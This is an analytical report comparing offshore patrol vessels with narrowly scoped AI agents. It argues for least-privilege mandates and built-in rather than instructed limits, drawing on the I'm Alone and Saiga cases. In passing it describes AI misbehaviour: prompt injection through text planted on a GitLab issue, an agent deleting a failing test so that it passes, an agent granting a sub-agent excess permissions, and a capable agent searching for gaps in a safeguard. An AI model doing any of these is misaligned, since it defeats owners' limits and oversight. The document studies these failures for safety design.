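# Offshore patrol vessels as a model for narrowly scoped AI agents

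## Patrol vessels, AI agents and the argument for small platforms

An offshore patrol vessel (OPV) is a lightly armed ship that polices a state's waters and can stay at sea for long periods. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. They are very different machines, but an owner can try to keep either one safe by setting narrow limits in advance on its task, where it may operate and what equipment or tools it may use. These limits make up its mandate.

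Organisations are building AI agents into critical systems, and on 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain in issuing guidance on how to adopt them carefully. The announcement lists new risks, including privilege escalation (a system gaining more access than its owner gave it), emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability. If an agent had so little access that even its worst failure would do little damage, most of these risks would matter much less. Patrol vessels can help test this idea because navies have already tried giving a platform a small job and small guns.

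### An ordinary patrol

In March 2024 an eight-person boarding team from New Zealand joined HMS Tamar, a British patrol vessel, in Auckland, and the ship went to look for illegal fishing around Fiji. Ships of this class are just over 90 metres long and have a crew of 45, according to Shephard Media's *RN commissions HMS Spey*. The ship searched Fiji's exclusive economic zone, the sea out to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where a state has rights over resources but not full sovereignty. The zone covers 1.29 million square kilometres, five times the size of the United Kingdom according to the Royal Navy (2024).

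Working with Fijian fisheries officers, the boarding teams intercepted and boarded 23 vessels to check for unlicensed fishing, poor crew welfare, pollution and trade in shark fins. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Royal New Zealand Navy team supports Fiji* (2024) reports that all 23 were complying with their licences, though several had minor faults in their long-line fishing. Local officials thought these might be due to a recent policy change that crews were still learning about.

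A patrol that does find something can be nearly as uneventful. In 2012 HMS Mersey, on routine patrol in the North Sea, sent a team to board a Dutch trawler 40 nautical miles off Norfolk. The team found that the cod-ends, the part of the net that holds the catch, were too small to let young fish out. The crew reported this to the Marine Management Organisation, the civilian agency that regulates English fisheries, and issued the trawler's captain a penalty of £8,000. The government published a news story about the penalty, *Royal Navy issues record fine for illegal fishing* (2012).

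Fisheries inspection, anti-smuggling patrol and border protection are constabulary tasks, meaning law enforcement at sea. Armando J. Heredia, a civilian observer of naval affairs writing for CIMSEC, a maritime security website, defines the OPV as a ship intended more for enforcement than combat, with only the weapons that enforcement needs. New Zealand's HMNZS Otago, for instance, has a 25 mm main gun, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *HMNZS Otago*. The work is also nearly continuous. In a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Fisheries* (2026), Angela Eagle said that England's two dedicated fisheries patrol vessels had each averaged more than 350 days at sea a year since 2022.

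### An ordinary task

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an equally routine example. A programmer asks an agent that operates a web browser to post a comment on "GitLab issue 745" saying that the work is done. GitLab is a service where programmers store code and track things to fix as numbered issues.

The model in this agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It needs tools to do anything else, like posting a comment. Tools are functions, such as opening a page, clicking or typing, that the surrounding software runs whenever the model writes a request for them. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from manipulation, describes how an agent runs. The model starts with a system prompt (standing instructions), the user's request and a list of tools. At each turn it either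 calls a tool or writes a final answer. A tool call changes something in the outside world and returns an observation, such as a search result or an email, which is added to the text the model works from at the next turn. The run counts as a success if the request has been fulfilled by the end, regardless of what the model writes in its final answer.

For issue 745, the cycle might take four or five turns: open the page, find the comment box, type, press the button, report back. GitLab accepts comments only from authenticated users, so the agent also needs a credential, a key or token that lets it use a service or reach data. The simplest credential here is the programmer's logged-in browser session. That session gives the agent far more access than it needs to post one comment, possibly including every project the programmer works on and whatever else is open in the browser.

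Christodorescu and colleagues would instead let the agent go to issue 745 and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the session. This applies least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires. The agent's mandate is similar to HMS Tamar's but far shorter-lived. If the programmer next asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent needs to read the page but no longer needs to write on it.

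### Three forms of misbehaviour

An agent or a ship can, for different reasons, do something its owner did not want, and how much a narrow mandate helps depends on the reason.

The simplest kind of failure is an honest mistake, where the system works towards the owner's goal but gets it wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to request $30, and the agent proposes to call the money-transfer tool, which would send money out of the user's account. An agent may also pick the right tool but fill in the wrong details, or guess what a vague instruction means. In one of the paper's cases, the agent takes an instruction as permission to pay overdue tickets, which the user never asked for. The paper calls all of these "misalignment", a word other writers mostly reserve for more worrying failures. The counterpart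 at sea is a grounding. Shephard Media's *Royal New Zealand Navy to reactivate OPV while awaiting fleet modernisation* recounts how HMNZS Manawanui, New Zealand's only dive and survey ship, ran aground in 2024 and became a total loss.

An outsider can also steer a system that is working as designed. They can do this through observations, which in the scheme of *RAISED* are the only text the model reads from beyond the agent's trust boundary. Someone who can post on issue 745 can leave instructions there, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it finds would not work, because some are legitimate, such as an instruction on a web page to enter a code from the user's inbox. Christodorescu and colleagues give a related example involving GitLab, in which an agent summarising one issue may notice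 that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They also describe eleven real attacks on agentic systems, which attackers carried out without sophisticated technical tools.

Published cases of an outsider steering a patrol ship are hard to find, and the nearest equivalent is probably a decoy. A smuggler might radio a false distress call to draw a patrol vessel to the wrong end of its zone. The ship would then be serving the smuggler, even though nobody had seized it and the captain had behaved properly. The captain cannot solve this by ignoring distress calls, for much the same reason that an AI agent cannot ignore everything it reads.

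The remaining form is a system that pursues something its owner did not want. A Federal Register notice (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, refers to models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal but not its purpose, or that otherwise pursue misaligned objectives. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures in delegating to agents, uses the category deceptive optimisation for an agent that exploits the task's wording or its surroundings to look successful. For example, an agent told to make a failing software test pass could delete the test.

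The naval counterpart is a crew that uses the ship for its own purposes, and privateering is the classic case. A privateer was a private ship with a government licence, called a letter of marque, to capture enemy vessels. In *Letters of Marque for AI Agents*, the blogger Alex @ Vibe Agent Making describes the terms for an American owner in 1812: a commission naming which ships the privateer could attack, a bond of $5,000 to $10,000, and a court ruling on every capture. A captain who captured ships without a commission was a pirate, even if his ship and guns were identical to a privateer's.

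These forms can be impossible to tell apart from outside. A stray transfer of $30 might be a slip, the work of a thief who planted an instruction, or an agent pursuing its own aim. Part of the appeal of a narrow mandate is that the owner does not need to know the cause if the limit holds regardless. But some causes test a limit harder than others. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a safeguard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. It would work very well against honest mistakes, but an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, and so, in principle, can a capable agent with its own aim.

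*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, adapts the fraud triangle, a theory that human fraud requires a pressure, an opportunity and a rationalisation. For agents, these become perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. This framework suggests that a small mandate, with fewer tools and credentials, reduces the opportunity but does not address the threat or the reasoning.

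### Direct and consequential damage

Direct damage is harm done by the system's own actions, such as the $30 that leaves the account or the ship that runs onto the reef. Consequential damage is harm that follows because other people, states or systems react to those actions.

When French fishing boats gathered at the port of St Helier to protest against Jersey's new fishing licence rules after Brexit, Britain sent two patrol vessels, HMS Severn and HMS Tamar, which later inspected boats off Fiji. Forces News' *Royal Navy Warships To Return From Jersey Patrol* reports that the ships went home once the French boats had left. Any effect they had on the dispute, good or bad, depended on how French fishermen and the two governments interpreted their arrival and had little to do with the calibre of their guns.

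A similar problem arose with software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Alex @ Vibe Agent Making also discusses. An airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had not authorised that promise, but a tribunal held it liable. The chatbot had only produced a wrong answer, which cost the airline money because the customer reasonably believed it and the tribunal ruled in his favour.

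### The argument in six premises

Writers in both fields have already made parts of the case for small platforms. Lee Willett, in Asian Military Review's *Constabulary Maritime* (2018), writes that sending coastguard ships instead of naval ones into disputed waters could count as a way of reducing risk. But he adds that China's coastguard has 10,000-tonne cutters, which might well deter a smaller neighbour even though they aren't naval ships. A post from the United Nations University argues that the challenge of AI agents is one of "boundedness" as well as intelligence.

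This report's comparison between patrol vessels and AI agents has no published source. The closest published comparison is with privateers, in a post by Alex @ Vibe Agent Making that also advertises its author's record-keeping software. The post likens the letter of marque to a delegation token, a signed credential that states what an agent may do and that the owner can revoke. The likeness is real, but a privateer had strong motives and ample means to exceed its commission, and mostly the prospect of losing a bond or a court case restrained it. An agent has no bond to lose, though its owner may. A patrol vessel is the better model for limiting damage because its owner restricts what it carries as well as what it may lawfully do.

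Put as six premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. An owner can draw a mandate so narrowly that a breach is recognisable. HMS Mersey's boarding team could settle the matter by examining a net, and a comment on any issue but 745 is plainly out of bounds. "Sort out my inbox" gives nobody such a test.

2. The limits of the mandate hold even when the system misbehaves. They have to survive a mistake, a planted instruction and an agent working against its owner's wishes, and the last two may involve a deliberate search for gaps.

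3. A system that can do little directly causes little damage overall. An agent's reach is everything it could change or disclose with the means it holds, which security engineers call the blast radius. The premise says that a small reach keeps consequential damage small too. The Air Canada case already counts against it, if only on the scale of one air fare.

4. Being small, cheap and single-purpose keeps the total small. Here the sum runs over every ship or agent in service. Nick Childs of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defence think tank, told Willett that smaller navies need "affordable platforms in sufficient numbers". Cheapness is a reason to have more of something, and it is far easier to start another copy of an agent than to build another ship.

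5. Someone can stop the system in time. HMS Tamar has people on the bridge at all hours. An agent's tool calls can move money, send emails or change files, sometimes irreversibly and before the user has noticed.

6. The mandate stays narrow. Heredia's article is largely a list of further jobs for OPVs in wartime, from escorting secondary convoys to listening for submarines, with missiles added where there is room. Willett warns that larger guns and anti-submarine equipment raise the price and blur the difference between a patrol ship and a warship. With agents the widening can come from the agent itself: *Babysitting AI Agents* counts it as a failure when an agent starts a second agent and gives it permissions beyond those its user delegated.

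If all six held, an owner could use an agent without first establishing that its model was trustworthy. One commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses a similar hope of building systems too weak to need full corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to accept correction.

Some premises matter more to the argument than others. If the limits fail whenever the system misbehaves, the owner still has to trust the model, and the narrow mandate is only a statement of intent. If limiting direct damage does not limit total damage, a system can stay within every limit and still cause harm through a diplomatic dispute or a legal case. The ability to intervene matters most where the other premises are weak. A crew can make up for a badly drawn mandate if it notices the trouble before the damage is done.

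## How navies limit a patrol vessel's zone, role and weapons

The argument for small platforms rests on the assumption that an owner can define a mandate narrowly enough for a breach to be recognisable. For a patrol vessel, the law sets the state's zone, the navy chooses the ship's role within it, and that role determines the size of the gun, hull and crew the state pays for. The captain also has orders on when to use force. Anyone can check some of these limits with a chart or by measuring the ship, but others depend on what an officer thought necessary at the time.

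### The legal zone

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most states have joined, a coastal state's powers shrink with distance from its coast. The state is sovereign in its territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles out. In the contiguous zone, from 12 to 24 nautical miles, its patrol vessels may also act to protect its customs, tax, immigration and health laws. Further out, the state has only the rights of the exclusive economic zone, where offshore patrol vessels do much of their work.

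Since those rights mostly concern resources, a patrol vessel may stop a foreign trawler in the zone, check its licence, nets and catch, arrest it and take it into port. The state must release the boat promptly if the owner posts a reasonable bond. But a patrol vessel may not stop a foreign ship just for sailing through the zone, and it may not enforce customs law there, except on artificial islands and installations such as oil platforms.

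Whether a captain can arrest a foreign ship depends on the suspected offence as well as the ship's location. Satellite navigation lets the captain know to within a few metres which side of the line the ship is on, but the same ship in the same place may be open to arrest for illegal fishing and immune from arrest for unpaid customs duty. The browser agent that may read GitLab issue 745 but not write on it is also limited by both place and act.

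The zone also has an exception. A smuggler or poacher could otherwise escape by crossing the line a few minutes ahead of the patrol vessel, so the law recognises a right of hot pursuit, which is the right to chase a ship out of one's own waters and arrest it on the high seas. Article 111 of the convention attaches conditions:

- The state has good reason to believe that the ship has broken a law that the state may enforce in that part of the sea.
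- The chase begins while the ship, or one of its boats, is still inside the zone in question.
- The pursuer first gives a signal to stop, from close enough for the ship to see or hear it.
- The chase continues without a break.
- The pursuer is a warship, a military aircraft or a clearly marked government ship or aircraft with authority to do this.
- The chase ends if the ship reaches the territorial sea of its own country or of a third one.

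A pursuer must meet all of these conditions to have the right to make the arrest, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, noted in a case described below. The conditions are encouraging for the first premise, because a logbook, a radar track or a witness can usually establish whether someone gave a signal or broke off a chase. Only the "good reason to believe" condition calls for much judgement.

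### The role, and Grove's case for a modest ship

Navies describe a patrol vessel's role much more loosely than lawyers describe its zone. Defence Equipment & Support, the British defence ministry's procurement body, lists border protection, counterterrorism, anti-smuggling and fishery patrols for the River class in *Offshore Patrol Vessels (OPVs)*. The Royal Australian Navy's *Arafura Class OPV* adds humanitarian and disaster relief, and allows for extra equipment packages, including drones and, in future, gear for dealing with mines. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Coast Guard commissions newest Sentinel-class cutter* that the new American ship will do search and rescue, drug and migrant interdiction, fisheries enforcement and "homeland defense".

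It's hard to think of a peacetime job that such a list would plainly exclude. "Maritime security" limits a captain about as little as "sort out my inbox" limits an agent. In practice, the work stays narrow because of the ship's limits and its specific orders for the week, such as looking for unlicensed fishing off Fiji.

Eric Grove, a British naval historian, argued in *The Future of Sea Power* (1990) that a navy wanting constabulary, or policing, capability would do best with small vessels of fairly high endurance and very limited armament, probably with some ability to operate a helicopter. Lee Willett describes the argument in Asian Military Review.

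Each feature follows from the job. The area is large and the offenders are scattered, so the ship has to stay out for a long time, and a helicopter lets the crew search far more water than they can see from the mast. Most offenders are fishing crews and smugglers in unarmoured boats, so a heavy gun adds cost but little benefit. Grove also wanted the ship to be tough, manoeuvrable and able to handle rough seas, because ships can jostle each other at close quarters in clashes over fisheries.

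Grove distinguished the constabulary ship from the corvette, a small warship that he put at 500 to 1,750 tons. A corvette can fight a little, close to home, but has limited endurance. The constabulary ship gives up most of the ability to fight so that it can stay at sea longer. Willett observes that these earlier discussions did not cover OPVs as such. Demand for OPVs grew as high-end warships became more expensive and navies could afford fewer, which left no suitable ship for police work far from shore.

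The case rests on cost and fitness for the task. As Willett presents the argument, Grove wasn't worried that a patrol vessel might turn on its owner or exceed its orders. Any protection against misuse is a by-product of buying no more ship than the job needs. That weakens the analogy with AI agents a little, since nobody designed the OPV to contain misbehaviour. But it also suggests that an owner may get some containment at no extra cost when the cheap option is also the limited one.

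Willett's list of requirements also reveals a tension in Grove's design. Endurance lets a ship operate farther from home, where it is more likely to meet someone who will not back down, so Willett suggests that today's OPVs may need slightly better sensors and weapons than Grove had in mind. Proposals to add missiles and anti-submarine equipment go much further.

### Guns, hulls, crews and prices

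Four current classes show how differently states have interpreted the same role. The frigate, a general-purpose warship that escorts other ships and fights submarines, aircraft and surface ships, is included for comparison. The figures for its size and crew come from *Flexibility and Affordability* (Lougheed, 2016), a staff-college paper in which a Canadian naval officer argued that Canada should buy OPVs. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.

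| Class | Displacement | Main gun | Top speed | Crew | Price per ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (United States) | about 360 t | 25 mm | 28 knots | 24 | about US$51m |
| Arafura (Australia) | 1,640 t | 25 mm | 20 knots | 40 | – |
| River, Batch 2 (Britain) | 2,000 t | 30 mm | 24 knots | 45 to 60 | about £117m |
| Okean (Russia) | 2,700 t | 76 mm | 21 knots | 44 | – |
| Frigate, for comparison | 6,000 to 8,000 t | usually 76 to 127 mm | usually 26 to 30 knots | over 200 | about C$2bn |

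The price column covers only contracts and budgets that divide cleanly by the number of ships. Bahtic reports that the US Coast Guard recently took up an option for ten more Sentinels for $507 million, and Lougheed reports that Britain paid about £350 million for three River-class ships. The two River-class crew figures come from Shephard Media and Defence Equipment & Support, and the higher one may include people who are not always aboard.

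The term "offshore patrol vessel" covers a wide range of sizes. Lougheed gives a range of 500 to 5,000 tonnes. The Sentinel class, which the US Coast Guard calls a fast response cutter, is smaller. Canada's new Arctic and offshore patrol ships are larger, at 6,615 tons according to Bahtic (2026), in *Canadian Navy commissions sixth and final AOPS*. They displace more than the frigates Canada had when Lougheed was writing, but their guns are slightly lighter than a River-class ship's.

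The Okean class has the opposite combination. Russia's coast guard, part of the FSB security service, uses these ships to protect the country's exclusive economic zone, fight smuggling and illegal migration, and help with rescues and firefighting. These duties and the crew of 44 are ordinary for a constabulary vessel, but the 76 mm gun can engage other ships, aircraft and targets on land. An observer who knew only the ship's official role would badly underestimate its firepower.

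An owner who wants to limit the damage a vessel can do therefore has to limit its weapons as well as its hull size. Navies can and do decide the two separately. In 2018, Asian Military Review expected Australia's new OPVs to carry a 40 mm gun, but the Royal Australian Navy now lists a 25 mm gun for a hull of much the same size.

Patrol vessels are also cheap only in relative terms. In 2016, replacing Canada's frigates and destroyers with up to 15 ships was expected to cost as much as C$30 billion, or C$2 billion per ship. A River-class ship cost £117 million, roughly C$235 million at the exchange rates of the time, or about an eighth as much. This comparison overstates the difference, because the British figure is a building contract and the Canadian one is the budget for a whole programme. Lougheed warns that exchange rates and labour costs make it difficult to compare even patrol ships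 with each other, but concludes that the British ships would cost less than half as much as Canada's Arctic patrol ships, which had a budget of C$2.8 billion for five.

The running costs probably matter as much. Lougheed estimates that an OPV needs 50 to 80 people where a frigate or destroyer needs more than 200, and it burns less fuel and has simpler systems to maintain. On this view, using a frigate to inspect fishing boats is wasteful. A Sentinel costs less than a third of what Britain paid for each River-class ship, but it is a much smaller vessel for shorter trips. £117 million is cheap for a navy that also buys frigates, but a small state may not be able to afford it, which may be one reason Fiji's fisheries officers were working from a British ship.

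A ship's hull, speed and crew limit what its captain can do, even without orders. Lougheed points out that a ship that can make only 17 knots, like Canada's Arctic patrol ships, would struggle to reach a merchant ship under pirate attack in time. An Arafura-class ship has 40 crew, berths for 60 and three boats, so it can probably inspect only a few vessels at once. These limits reduce the harm a badly behaved captain could do, but they also take away some of the gentler options, since a ship that still has its gun may be too slow to come alongside a suspect vessel or have too few people to board it.

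### Orders on using force

The last limit is the captain's instructions on when to shoot. Patrol vessels have long signaled a suspect ship to stop before firing, by flag, light, siren or radio. If the ship keeps going, the crew may fire across its bow. They may fire at the ship only as a last resort, after a warning, and must make every effort to avoid endangering life.

This sequence is based on a rule of proportion. US Coast Guard officers, for example, may use only the force that is reasonably necessary under the circumstances. This is much harder to check than a gun's calibre or a ship's position, because whether force was necessary depends on what else the officers could have done. Their options depend on the weather, the speed of both ships and how many people were available to board.

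In the 1920s the instructions were looser. American law authorised the Coast Guard to use "all necessary force" to make a suspect ship comply. Canadian law went further in one respect, allowing a government vessel to fire a signal gun and then fire into a ship that still refused to stop. In 1923 the crew of a Canadian fisheries patrol ship chased an American fishing boat out of Canadian waters and fired into it, killing a man. The US government did not protest at the time. In 1929 a similar case arose with the two countries' roles reversed.

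### The sinking of the *I'm Alone*

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the sale of alcohol, and smugglers supplied it by sea. Their ships waited outside American territorial waters, which then extended only three miles, and passed the liquor to small fast boats that took it ashore. In 1924 Britain, acting for Canada too, agreed to let American officers board British-flagged ships further out, up to the distance from shore the suspect ship could cover in one hour.

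The treaty set out the officers' powers in steps. They could board a ship to ask questions and look at its papers. If that gave them reasonable grounds for suspicion, they could search it, and if they had reasonable cause to believe it was smuggling, they could seize it and take it into port. The mandate was narrow, covering one type of cargo, one group of ships and one strip of sea.

At dawn on 20 March 1929 the crew of the Coast Guard patrol boat *Wolcott* found the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian schooner and well-known liquor smuggler, off Louisiana. Its captain, John Randell, refused to stop and headed out to sea. The *Wolcott*'s commander, Frank Paul, went aboard alone and unarmed and talked to Randell for an hour and a half without success. Paul's crew then shot through the schooner's sails and rigging until their gun jammed. They could not put a boarding party on the schooner because the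 sea was rough, it kept up its speed and the *Wolcott* was short of men.

The chase lasted two days. Coast Guard headquarters had authorised the local commander to use all his force to seize the schooner if he was satisfied that it had been within twelve miles of the coast. The *Wolcott*'s orders were not to let the schooner escape under any conditions, and to tow it to New Orleans. On the morning of 22 March a second patrol boat, the *Dexter*, arrived. When Randell refused again, the *Dexter*'s crew fired into the schooner's hull until it sank, more than 200 miles from the American coast. The two crews pulled the nine men out of the water, but one of them, Leon Mainguy, had drowned.

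The *Dexter* was a small, cheap, single-purpose boat of 210 tons with a top speed of 12 knots. Its gun had a three-inch (76 mm) bore, the same as the Okean class today. A lighter weapon might have left the smuggler's ship afloat. In the same period, a Canadian customs crew fired more than a thousand machine-gun rounds into another smuggler's hull, and that ship needed a complete refit but didn't sink.

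Two commissioners, one from each country's supreme court, heard the case under the 1924 treaty. Their reports appear in the United Nations' *S.S. "I'm Alone" (Canada, United States)* (1935). They held that the Coast Guard could use "necessary and reasonable force" to board, search, seize and bring in a suspect ship, and that if the ship sank incidentally, the pursuers might be blameless. But the United States admitted that the *Dexter*'s crew had sunk the schooner on purpose. The commissioners found in 1933 that nothing in the treaty justified the deliberate sinking, and they added in their final report of January 1935 that no principle of international law justified it either.

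The commissioners recommended that the United States acknowledge the illegality, apologise to Canada and pay it $25,000. They awarded nothing for the ship or its cargo, because an almost entirely American group had in fact owned and controlled the schooner and used it for smuggling. The captain, the crew and the families of the dead received a further $25,666.50 between them, including $10,185 for Mainguy's widow and children. The commissioners treated the crew as uninvolved in the smuggling conspiracy, even though Randell had freely told reporters that he was a bootlegger.

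On the use of force, the mandate satisfied the first premise. The treaty permitted boarding, searching and seizing, and sinking a ship on purpose is none of these. But the breach was recognisable partly because the Americans admitted that they meant to sink the schooner. If they had said they fired the same shells to disable it, the commissioners would have had to answer the far harder question of how much force was reasonable in a rough sea against a captain who would not stop.

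The zone was much harder to determine, although it looked like the most precise limit. The Coast Guard first calculated that the schooner had been 10.8 miles from shore, and later, using the position of a passing tanker, no more than 8.5. Randell had told Paul it was 14. The treaty limit was the distance the schooner could travel in an hour or, if the smugglers meant to land the liquor in another boat, the distance that boat could travel in an hour. On 20 March no such boat had arrived.

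In 1933 the commissioners had reached neither agreement nor final disagreement on whether a pursuit that began within an hour's sailing of the coast could lawfully continue beyond it. They assumed for the sake of argument that it could and decided the case on the sinking, so nearly six years after the event, nobody had ruled on whether the *Dexter* had any right to chase the schooner. An owner who defines an agent's limits by something as changeable as an hour's sailing distance, such as whatever files are "relevant" to a task, should expect similar arguments.

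The narrow treaty also failed to restrain the patrol boats' crews on the day. They had a firm goal of preventing an escape but only a vague limit on how to achieve it, and as their other options ran out, they put the goal ahead of the limit.

### The arrest of the *Saiga*

The *M/V Saiga* case involved a different kind of overreach, because the state itself had drawn the mandate too widely. The *Saiga* was a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold diesel to fishing boats at sea, a trade called bunkering. It left Dakar, Senegal, on 24 October 1997 with about 5,400 tonnes of fuel. Three days later it supplied three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from the Guinean island of Alcatraz, then sailed south out of Guinea's exclusive economic zone.

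On the morning of 28 October a Guinean patrol boat caught up with the tanker beyond the zone's southern limit. The officers fired at it with live ammunition, boarded it and took it to Conakry, Guinea's capital. The authorities there detained the master, unloaded more than 4,900 tonnes of fuel and charged him with importing the fuel without declaring it. In December a Guinean court convicted him and fined him more than 15 billion Guinean francs. An appeal court upheld the judgment and added a six-month suspended prison sentence.

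As far as the arrest went, the patrol boat's crew had enforced Guinean law correctly. Guinea applied its customs law within a "customs radius" that reached into its exclusive economic zone, and selling untaxed fuel there was an offence. Saint Vincent took the dispute to ITLOS. According to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999), the judges found that the convention did not let Guinea apply its customs law in that way. The arrest, the prosecution and the confiscation of the cargo were therefore all unlawful.

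Guinea argued that the public interest justified its customs law, but the judges replied that accepting this argument would curtail other states' rights in the zone. They also rejected its plea of necessity because, however much Guinea needed the tax on fuel sales, extending its customs law out to sea was not the only way to protect that revenue. Its claim of hot pursuit failed several conditions, since the patrol boat had interrupted the chase, nobody had given a signal before it began, and the *Saiga* had broken no law that Guinea was entitled to enforce there. The judges added that the claim would still have failed if Guinea had relied on the contiguous zone.

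The judges criticized the shooting most harshly. The *Saiga* was almost fully loaded, sat low in the water and could make at most 10 knots, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. Instead, they fired on it from a fast-moving boat without giving the required signals and warnings. Once aboard, they met no resistance but fired indiscriminately on deck and used gunfire to stop the engine. They severely injured two people and damaged equipment in the engine and radio rooms.

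The *Wolcott*'s crew could at least say that they had been unable to board, but the Guinean officers fired despite having every advantage a patrol vessel could have over a suspect. Better boats and calmer seas make restraint easier, but they evidently don't guarantee it. The officers also didn't need a heavy naval gun to do serious harm, because most of the damage the judges described came from firearms used on board.

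The judges ruled by eighteen votes to two that Guinea had violated Saint Vincent's rights, and they awarded compensation of $2,123,357 with interest, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Awards US $2,123,357 as Compensation for Arrest and Detention of Vessel* (1999). The large majority suggests that the breach was clear to anyone who applied the convention. But anyone who applied Guinean law would have seen no breach, since one court had convicted the master under that law and an appeal court had upheld the judgment. People can recognise a breach only by reference to a particular statement of the mandate, and the patrol boat's crew were following a different one from the judges. Similarly, if an owner gives an AI agent access to data that the owner has no right to share, the agent could commit a breach while its logs show it keeping within its permissions.

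Both sides had also asked the judges about bunkering in the exclusive economic zone in general, but the judges declined to answer because they could decide the case without doing so. In 2014, in the case of another tanker, the *Virginia G*, the tribunal held that a coastal state may regulate the refuelling of foreign vessels that fish in its zone. Until then, a patrol captain who met a tanker like the *Saiga* had clear rules on signals, pursuit and gunfire, but no settled rule on whether the captain had authority over fuel sales.

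ITLOS intervened once while the harm was still happening. On 4 December 1997, five weeks after the arrest, it ordered Guinea to promptly release the ship and crew in return for a $400,000 bond. A Guinean court convicted the master thirteen days later, and the *Saiga* did not leave until 28 February 1998.

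## Limits that are built in, enforced from outside or only instructed

Suppose a navy wants to be sure that the crew of a patrol vessel will never shell a harbour. It could buy a ship without a gun heavy enough to do so, fit a heavy gun with a lock that only headquarters can open, or order the captain not to fire. On most days these measures work equally well, but the second premise of the argument for small platforms requires a mandate's limits to hold even when the system misbehaves.

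Leaving out the gun is a built-in limit, which holds because the system lacks the means to exceed it. The lock is a permission limit, because something outside the system blocks the action. The order is an instruction limit, which holds only if the system understands and obeys its owner's instructions.

These limits fail in different ways. A crew can get past the built-in limit only if they find or are given a bigger gun. The lock fails if someone fitted it badly, left it open or overlooked a way round it. The order fails as soon as the captain misreads or ignores it. Misbehaviour often consists of misreading or ignoring an owner's wishes, so an instructed limit is least reliable in the situation the second premise is about.

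### Kletz and the chemical plant

Chemical engineers face a similar choice when they design a plant. Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in industrial safety, describes the usual procedure in *Inherently Safer Plants* as finding the hazards and then adding equipment to control them. He preferred to avoid the hazards by changing the design. A designer might use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, or use it in a less dangerous form. Using less followed the principle that "what you don't have, can't leak". The idea is much older than the chemical industry. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of building a riverside village on high ground instead of relying on walls to keep out floods.

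Two disasters supported Kletz's approach. In 1974, flammable liquid leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and caused a huge explosion. The plant held a lot of the liquid, hot and under pressure, because only a little reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recirculated. In 1984, a toxic chemical, methyl isocyanate, leaked from a pesticide factory at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. The factory made the chemical in one step and used it in another, so storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the factory had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

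Kletz also warned against confusing a simple safeguard with the absence of a hazard. Water sprays help in a fire only if someone or something turns them on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't need turning on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not replace it. If the designer can use a material that doesn't burn, neither safeguard is necessary. A permission limit is like the insulation. It can work without cooperation from the system it contains, but somebody has to install it properly and keep it in place.

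A hazard can be partly removed. Kletz's aim was to use so little of a dangerous material that it would hardly matter if all of it leaked. A crew can still kill people with a 25 mm gun, but the most harm they can do is much less than with a 76 mm gun. Reducing a hazard can also save money, because a plant that holds less material needs smaller equipment, just as a lightly armed patrol ship costs less than a warship.

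Kletz acknowledged that none of the methods works in every plant. A design that removes one hazard may also introduce another, for example by using a machine with more moving parts.

### A patrol vessel's limits

The clearest built-in limit on an offshore patrol vessel is its lack of a heavy gun. Its top speed and crew size are also built in. These limits still apply if the captain goes rogue, misunderstands an order or believes a false distress call, because the ship has the same gun, engines and crew.

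The patrol boundary, by contrast, is only an instruction. Nothing physically stops a ship at the edge of an exclusive economic zone, and fuel doesn't confine it either. Long endurance is one of the main reasons to buy an OPV, and HMS Tamar has worked off both Jersey and Fiji, on opposite sides of the world. A ship stays inside the boundary because its captain checks the chart and obeys the law. The rules on using force are also instructions.

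Permission limits are rarer at sea. Headquarters can refuse a captain's request to open fire, but that refusal is only another order if the crew can fire the gun anyway. Some nuclear weapons have locks that need a code from higher command, but the gun on a patrol vessel ordinarily has nothing similar. Courts can't usually prevent a shooting either, because they rule long after the event. The judges in the *Saiga* case, for example, could award compensation only after the shooting had happened.

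A patrol vessel therefore has built-in limits on how much force its crew can use, while instructions mostly determine where and against whom they may use it. When the instructions fail, the built-in limits still affect how much harm the crew can do. The *Dexter*'s crew sank the *I'm Alone* with their three-inch gun, while the Canadian customs crew, who were hardly more restrained, had only machine guns and left their smuggler afloat.

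### An AI agent's limits

An OPV cannot do a destroyer's job, but an agent set up to post comments on GitLab usually runs on a general-purpose language model that can also write software, draft contracts and look for security flaws. The agent's narrowness comes mostly from the permissions and instructions that its owner adds.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast an AI agent with a phone app. A developer generally builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, and so can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check that list against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check, because in effect it writes a new program for each request. Its owner may not know which permissions it needs until the user makes a request.

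Refusals that developers train into a model belong with the instruction limits, even if they are more reliable than a line in a prompt. They can look built in, but the model still has the means to take the refused action. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something works only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context.

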